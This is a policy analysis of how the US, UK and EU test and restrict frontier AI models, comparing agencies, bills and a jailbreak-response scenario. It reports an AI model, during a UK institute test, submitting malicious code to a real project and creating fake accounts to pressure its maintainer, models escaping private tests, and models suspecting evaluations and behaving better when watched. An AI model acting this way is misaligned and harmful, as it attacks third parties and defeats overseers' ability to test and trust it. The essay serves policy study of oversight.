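The order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they met the deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. More details emerged after officials met leading technology companies on 4 August, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

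Under the framework, developers can submit closed models, which run only on servers the developer controls. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the text states that nothing in it restricts open models, whose weights anyone can download, after their release. Nobody can recall published weights, so open models should be examined before they are released.

Many of the best open models are Chinese, and their developers have no reason to seek the US government's goodwill. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted by Axios, said the framework was never the right tool for models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House, thought the exemption might even help Chinese companies. American developers can keep an intruder away from their newest models, but the intruder can still download an open Chinese one.

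Secrecy may also favour large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the biggest developers had read the rules while open-source developers had largely been left out. Stan also reported that groups on both the left and the right wanted the text published. A small developer cannot easily prepare for rules it has not seen. Stigler's theory would predict this kind of advantage, but the government's wish to protect its cyber tests could produce the same result.

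The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not establish, among other things, which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

On 29 September the administration unveiled another voluntary arrangement, an accord with the industry, and Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Five days later, news reports described a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, with Vance and the Treasury Secretary as members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). In November the administration had still not explained how it would monitor compliance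 with the accord, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Congress had passed no law on the subject by early December.

### Is it licensing?

Adam Conner calls the system "de facto licensing". He wrote both the Lawfare article on the open questions and the article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. He argues that the government now sets the standards for a powerful model and decides who gets early access and when the public can use it. No single step amounts to a licence, but a developer that remembers the June order will treat the government's requests as requirements.

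The argument is persuasive about GPT-5.6 but less so about the wording of the order, which Conner thinks the export controls contradicted. "Licensing" may also be too favourable a description, because a company applying for a licence can normally read the conditions, meet them and appeal if the agency refuses. The makers of Makena could demand a hearing before the FDA took their drug off the market. A developer that receives an informal request from the White House has no decision to appeal and no public reasons to challenge.

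Conner also worries about favouritism. Before an election, officials could secretly name one political party's national committee as a trusted partner but not the other's. They could also hold back a model whose maker competes with a company the president's family has invested in. Conner gives no evidence that anyone has done this, but outsiders would struggle to find any because the rules and the list of partners are confidential.

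### CAISI: a small budget and an acting director

CAISI is small but had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models by May 2026, according to the Miami Herald. The Associated Press puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. With CAISI's budget at $10 million, the two ratios imply a British budget of about $80 million or just under $60 million. Different years or exchange rates might explain the difference between the estimates, but CAISI is much smaller on either figure.

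Its leadership has been unstable. In April Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the director's job after four days. Transformer blames the White House and says people attributed the decision partly to the White House's hostility towards Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported more neutrally that the Commerce Department picked someone else while Burns was still completing the hiring process. Both accounts rely at least partly on unnamed sources, so the dismissal is much better established than the motive.

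Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department said it had always meant the appointment to be temporary and expected to name a new director within weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Sixteen weeks later, the Associated Press found that the head of its parent institute was still running CAISI.

In June the administration told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while officials carried out the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo summarized in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause did not cover everything, although critics often describe it as a complete stop. CAISI's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out a week after the Journal's story. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish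 where possible, arguing that open findings help other researchers (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

After an order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in government language, CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its official duties are to test American models for dangers, serve as the industry's main contact in government, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. These duties can conflict, because an employee who finds a serious flaw in an American model may give foreign regulators their best argument for regulation.

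Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress inconvenient findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money.

The other American testers have different problems. The NSA knows a great deal about hacking but works in secret. CISA lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under the Trump administration, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

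### The UK AI Security Institute

The British institute, AISI, has more people. It lists more than 100 technical staff and a chief technology officer who used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Its job advertisements in 2025 offered researchers up to about £145,000 a year, which is high for the British civil service but well below what leading developers pay. Its leadership is also not entirely settled. The director is interim, and Geoffrey Irving had left by October, although the institute's website still named him as chief scientist.

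The institute's tests have produced some of the clearest public evidence of what new models can do. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), it reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra did so at a median cost of $168. As of April, the hardest network any model had broken into was the institute's small, weakly defended one. The conditions favoured the models, which faced no active defenders, ran without safeguards and had some extra starting access that the institute had granted by mistake.

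OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra the previous month. The institute could not have prevented this, because it has no legal power to demand a model, delay its release or withdraw it. It depends on developers cooperating and, as it discovered in the autumn, on the American government allowing them to.

In September 2026 the White House ordered American companies to stop sharing their latest models with British safety officials, and Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos 5.1. Citing British newspapers, Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the White House had reversed its decision by 11 October after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. During those weeks the institute's researchers still had the skills to test the newest models, but they lacked access. An agency with a legal right of access might have gone to court, but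 an American company facing conflicting demands from the two governments would probably have obeyed its own.

Testing before release also has a technical problem that better access will not solve, which is that models may suspect they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its makers intend. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would with real users. This weakens tests of how a model chooses to act more than tests of what it can do, because a model that breaks into a network during a test has shown that it can, whether or not it knew it was being tested.

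### A public tester causes an incident

In July 2026 the institute was testing Claude Mythos 5 with an internet connection and without its cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

Its investigators later replayed the situation, according to *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real person unconnected to the test, although it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so they may have improved partly because they suspected a test. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

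The institute had good reason to remove the safeguards, since a tester can't learn what a model could do for a user with a jailbreak if the model refuses to attack. But removing them makes a tester's laboratory one of the more dangerous places to run a model, and a public body can make mistakes there as easily as a company can. Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed similar escapes from their own tests. Giving unreleased models to more agencies would add examiners but also places where an accident could happen, so any right of access should come with rules about internet connections and who watches the test.

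### The European Commission

The European Commission has the legal powers that the British institute lacks. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents and information about a general-purpose model and evaluate the model, either directly or through independent experts it appoints. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). RUSI contrasts the AI Act, which is published, with the classified American threshold.

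Those powers have not yet produced fast action. In August, Conner wrote of numerous recently disclosed incidents in which AI models had hacked other systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The reported questions came about two months after the first disclosures, and the planned investigations would begin about four months after them. The Commission would then have to gather evidence and hear the companies.

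In the Grok case, the Commission opened an investigation 26 days after the surge in images began. Those images were public, whereas the hacking began inside companies' private tests, so the Commission may have had to learn the basic facts from the companies. It was also using new powers for the first time.

The Act may not cover these incidents. Some lawyers argue that such testing falls under its research exemption, The Next Web reported in October. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A model that breaks out of a closed test and attacks someone else's server has reached the real world, though its developer never planned to test it there. The companies would still have a reasonable case, and a court might take years to decide it.

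Legal power can also make information harder to obtain. RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. The British institute can only embarrass them, so they have less to fear from it. Aghion and Tirole's model would predict this difference. A right to demand documents partly solves this problem, but a regulator has to know which documents to ask for.

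### Expertise, information and power

The table shows how the relevant abilities were divided in December 2026.

| Body | Expertise | Information | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Deep knowledge of its own model | Everything the model does on its servers | Can withhold or withdraw a hosted model |
| CAISI | Real but thinly staffed | Whatever developers agree to share | None |
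| NSA | Strong on hacking | Secret intelligence and voluntary access to models | Sets the threshold for review but cannot block |
| US Commerce Department | Relies on CAISI for technical analysis | Tips, such as Amazon's, and other agencies' tests | Can restrict exports within hours |
| AISI | Over 100 technical staff | Unreleased models, if Washington allows it | None |
| European Commission | Can appoint outside experts | Can demand documents and access | Can restrict sales in the EU and impose fines |

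Suppose a week before an American model's release, AISI finds a way to make it produce a working attack on the water utility's control system. AISI can tell the developer and British ministers, but neither the institute nor the ministers can stop an American release. The Commerce Department could use export law again if someone told it about the finding, but it would probably ask CAISI to check the finding first. The Commission could keep the model out of Europe, but would have to gather its own evidence. The developer could confirm the result and postpone the release on the same day, but it alone would lose revenue from the delay.

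## Proposals for dividing the decision

Reformers have proposed five main ways to combine expertise and power. They differ in who judges a model, who can restrict it and who can correct a mistake.

| Design | Who detects | Who judges | Who can restrict | Speed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer under transparency laws | Developer, or an outsider who tells it | Developer | Developer | Hours, if it is willing | The company's own process, then the courts |
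| Review before release | Public testers | Public body | Public body | Weeks, before anyone can misuse the model | Depends on the law |
| Temporary executive power | Anyone who reports a danger | A minister, advised by testers | The minister | Hours or days | Hearing, court, possibly Congress |
| Licensed verifiers | Private auditors | Private auditors | Developer, or government after a referral | Days | Against the government's order |
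| Evaluators inside the company | Resident officials | Officials | Commerce Secretary | Possibly hours | Promised, details unsettled |

### The developer decides and publishes its rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves decisions about access with the developer. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois have similar laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice became law.

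These laws do not slow the developer down, and a company that breaks its published promises risks a fine. But California defines a "critical safety incident" as an event such as actual catastrophic harm or a model deceiving its own developer. A jailbreak that nobody has yet used to hurt anyone does not count, so Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 would probably not have qualified.

Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a federal version of these laws that OpenAI proposed in June. The developer would write the framework and the report, and would decide what to redact as a trade secret or security risk. An annual audit would test whether the developer followed its framework, but not whether the report was complete. Khan suggests also filing an unredacted copy confidentially with a regulator, which would be cheap and would let the regulator check the omissions.

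A published rule can still be weak. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups asked the Senate for binding government standards, arguing that companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules". A user who loses access by mistake still appeals to the company.

### Review before release

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, proposes that no leading model go on sale in the United States until an independent reviewer has judged it safe. The reviewer could be CAISI or a licensed private auditor. Defenders of critical infrastructure would get the model first, and any decision to block it would have a time limit.

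Sexton cautions that CAISI, if chosen, might become as slow as the FDA, and that a president could misuse the power to approve releases. CAISI would also need far more money. Sexton asks for at least $100 million and puts its budget at $15 million, somewhat above the Associated Press's figure.

OpenAI's June proposal deals with delay by setting a deadline. CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI did not finish in time. Khan points out that such a review binds developers only to the extent that CAISI can keep up.

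Suppose CAISI has four teams, each team needs a month to review a model, and developers can release a model after a month even if its review is unfinished. If developers submit six models in the same month, two will be released unexamined. A developer worried about its results would therefore have an incentive to submit in the busiest month. If unfinished reviews blocked release instead, the same staff shortage would cause wrongful restriction. Allowing a single short extension, with published reasons, would be a reasonable compromise, but no deadline rule can make up for having too few teams.

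Anthropic proposed a stricter system eight days after OpenAI made its proposal. According to Khan, it resembles the Federal Aviation Administration's testing of aircraft, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed the tests. The power to reverse a release would help with jailbreaks invented after it.

### A temporary power to restrict

In his article for the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model quickly. He wants Congress to grant that power for a limited time, with safeguards. The administration would have to disclose what it had done, the developer could go to court, and Congress might be able to override the decision. These safeguards would apply whatever law the administration used and cover open models as well.

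Conner does not specify a time limit or a standard of proof. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, had both. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, which the Commerce Secretary could issue on a preliminary finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". A final order would require a full written finding and last up to 90 days. Each order would have to include its reasons and the conditions for ending it. The developer could request a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court.

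Anthropic had none of these protections in June. But the two orders together could keep a model off the market for 135 days, more than seven times as long as the Fable 5 shutdown. The timing of the hearing therefore matters as much as the right to one, because a company that won its case after that long might find its model already out of date.

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also set a high threshold, covering only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It excluded information that anyone could find elsewhere, unless the other source was itself an AI model. Anthropic could not have relied on this exception, because its main defence of Fable 5 was that other models could find the same flaws. It might still have argued that the help was "publicly available", which the bill mentions separately.

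The July bill made these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could still have cited a different concern, such as foreign spying, and used export law again. Conner's safeguards would cover that case because they do not depend on the reason given.

Congress would have difficulty overriding a president's order. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by its own vote alone. It has to pass a law, which the president would presumably veto if it overturned his own order, and overcoming a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Congress would have more control if the order expired unless both chambers voted to extend it.

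Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would instead give the emergency power to the Department of Homeland Security, which could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Homeland Security would probably depend on experts at CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, to test the model.

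### Licensed private verifiers

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that the government license private regulators and require every AI developer to buy the services of one. The government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum rate of some harm, and the private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways to achieve them. Any regulator that failed to do so would lose its licence.

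The difficulty is measuring results. A government can count frauds, but years may pass without a catastrophe even if every private regulator is careless. For the worst dangers, it would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which would require much of the expertise it had hoped to get from them.

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, proposes a more modest start in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. Licensed auditors would check whether a developer follows its own safety framework and how it manages AI systems that do AI research. One body might cover cyberattacks and another biology. Ball writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have indicated some support for the general idea. He disclosed that he was about to join OpenAI and is affiliated with Fathom, an organization that calls such auditors "independent verification organizations".

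Ball's interest does not refute his arguments. He argues that private auditors could pay more than the civil service, buy computing power quickly and win acceptance abroad more easily than a body tied to one American president. He prefers auditing the company to approving each model because developers produce many models and may soon update them daily or even continuously. Ball answers the objection that auditors would only be enforcing the developer's own rules by saying that nobody yet knows how to write excellent ones and that developers are best placed to begin. That is a fair reason to start with developers' frameworks, but doing so lets developers decide how strict the audit can be.

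Ball suggests that a certified developer might receive some protection from lawsuits. This could make the developer less careful, because it would bear less of the harm, and the auditor would have to be good enough to make up for that.

Developers are the most likely to capture verifiers, because they choose and pay them. Khan counts roughly five leading developers. A verifier with two of them as clients would lose about half its income if one left, and its staff might hope for jobs at either developer.

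Esther Duflo and colleagues studied this kind of problem among pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, in "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors" (2013). Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. Repeat checks would be less conclusive for AI, because judging a model is much harder than measuring smoke. Random assignment and a common fund would work the same way, and neither requires the government to do the audits.

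The July FRONTIER Act relied on licensing conditions instead. A verifier had to show it was independent of the AI industry. It would lose its licence if the models it assessed proved too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored adequate advice. This would give verifiers a reason to find faults, but also to list every conceivable one, much as banks file too many reports. Enforcement would also depend on a Commerce official, who could use licences to put political pressure on verifiers.

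Developers may have to hire auditors before any such law passes. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given developers until 31 December to do so.

### Government evaluators inside the company

The draft SAFE AI Act would station government evaluators at AI developers to test models before the companies release them or even use them internally. This would cover accidents that happen before a pre-release review, such as the 2026 cases in which models escaped from private tests. A resident evaluator could also hear of a jailbreak as soon as the company's staff do and start testing without waiting for access. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff called truly independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard.

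An earlier paper helps in choosing between officials and private auditors. Merlin Stein and co-authors, in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), compared nine systems of inspection in other industries and derived three steps for assigning the work:

- Assess how much harm the product could do. Greater danger favours a public body.
- Ask how sensitive the information is. An evaluator who needs secret intelligence, or a model's weights, should more often be a public official.
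- Estimate how hard it is to verify the company's claims. If checking is expensive and outsiders cannot easily tell a good audit from a bad one, a private market will not reward the good one.

Stein and co-authors concluded that public bodies should take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests, especially those that look inside the model. Private auditors under public supervision could handle company governance, security and tests that only use the model from outside. This conclusion supports SAFE AI's use of officials to test dangerous capabilities and Ball's use of private firms to check whether a company follows its procedures.

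Officials would have to be numerous. Stein and co-authors thought that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of employees. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one post staffed day and night takes about five people. Four specialists on duty at each of five developers would require

4 × 5 × 5 = 100 people

before anyone managed them or went on a training course. CAISI has nothing like that many to spare.

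Evaluators who spend years at one company may also start to think like its staff. For this reason, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits inspectors stationed at nuclear plants to seven years at any one site. AI evaluators might need to move sooner, but each move would mean losing knowledge of the developer's systems. And seeing a problem does not ensure that someone fixes it, as regulators found with TD Bank.

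### Three bills in Congress

Hashim and colleagues compare three bills that had combined parts of these designs by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Sen. Schiff (Democrat) | Rep. Trahan (Democrat) | Reps. Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Rep. Maloy (Republican) |
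| Status | New bill, announced 3 December | New version of a July bill | Discussion draft |
| Who tests models | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Before release | Developer needs approval | No binding federal safety standards | Model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |

MONITOR, which Schiff announced (Targeted News Service), is the closest of the three proposals to drug licensing. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Formalizing that practice would be an improvement if developers could read the conditions and challenge a refusal.

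The original FRONTIER Act went to two House committees in July, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 9925*. It would have replaced state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, but the new version would not. Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the original, has not formally joined the new one, though Trahan says they are still talking. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the July bill "a visibility bill at heart". Sexton objected that it never required anyone to decide whether to block a model before its release. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have had 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, a long delay if the model was already in use.

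SAFE AI, the most far-reaching proposal, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require human oversight, which would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises due process and a "targeted" emergency power.

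The timetable weakens SAFE AI. The Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. If the bill became law in January 2027, the Secretary might have to make decisions about halts without the resident evaluators who are supposed to inform them until mid-2028. Funding CAISI before granting the emergency power, or at least at the same time, would reduce the risk of another badly explained shutdown.

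None of the bills is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when every unfinished bill lapses, so the sponsors will have to introduce them again.

Developers are also trying to influence the text of the law. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Hashim favours strong regulation, and Anthropic may sincerely think its bill workable. Still, the draft is hard to reconcile with the aviation-style system Anthropic had proposed in June. Capture of the law would do more lasting damage than capture of an inspector, because even an honest inspector would have to apply the law as written.

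### A jailbreak on a Friday evening

Suppose a researcher finds a way to make a hosted model write working attacks on the control software used by water utilities, and reports it to the developer and CAISI on a Friday evening. In one design, the developer decides whether to restrict access. In the other, the Commerce Department decides, using a temporary power like the one in the July FRONTIER Act, while the developer waits.

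| Time | The developer decides | The Commerce Department decides |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 6 p.m. | The safety team on call opens the report | CAISI's duty officer opens the report and calls in testers |
| 8 p.m. | The team reproduces one attack | CAISI asks the developer for access and records |
| 10 p.m. | Managers switch the model off or decide the flaw is minor | Testers start work while the model stays on |
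| Saturday, 10 a.m. | Engineers work on a repair | CAISI reports how far the jailbreak reaches |
| 2 p.m. | Engineers continue the repair | The Secretary signs a provisional order or declines to |
| Monday, 9 a.m. | Customers complain if the model is off | The developer asks for a hearing if the model is off |
| 6 p.m. | The repair is ready and any shutdown ends | The repair is ready and the Secretary ends any order |

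Suppose the developer would switch off the model in 70% of cases where the jailbreak is serious, and in 10% of cases where it is harmless. The department loses no revenue and fears blame for an attack, so it would act in 95% of serious cases and 40% of harmless ones. A serious jailbreak then leaves the model open to attackers for an average of

developer: 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 72 = 24.4 hours

department: 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 72 = 22.6 hours

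The developer's sixteen-hour lead almost exactly offsets its greater reluctance. But when the jailbreak is harmless, the developer causes an average of 6.8 hours of needless shutdown (0.1 × 68), compared with 20.8 hours for the department (0.4 × 52).

To compare the two errors, count an hour of needless shutdown as 1 unit of harm and an hour of exposure to a serious jailbreak as 20. If one report in ten is serious, the expected harm from errors is

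developer: 0.1 × 20 × 24.4 + 0.9 × 6.8 = 55

department: 0.1 × 20 × 22.6 + 0.9 × 20.8 = 64

Small changes in the assumptions reverse the result.

| Assumption | Developer | Department | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 55 | 64 | Developer |
| The developer acts in only half of serious cases | 82 | 64 | Department |
| The department can act by 2 a.m. on Saturday | 55 | 45 | Department |
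| Half of such reports are serious | 247 | 236 | Department |

The comparison depends most on whether the developer will switch off its own product and whether the agency has testers working outside office hours. An inspector could estimate the developer's willingness from its past decisions, including reports it dismissed. The agency could measure its after-hours coverage by running an unannounced drill.

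The example also assumes that only the developer or the department may act, not both. If the developer could switch the model off at 10 p.m. and the department could still step in on Saturday, the expected harm would fall to about 42, below either figure in the first row. Needless shutdowns would become more common, but serious jailbreaks would stay open for less than ten hours on average. The reduction in harm would be smaller if each relied on the other, as opioid distributors and the DEA did.
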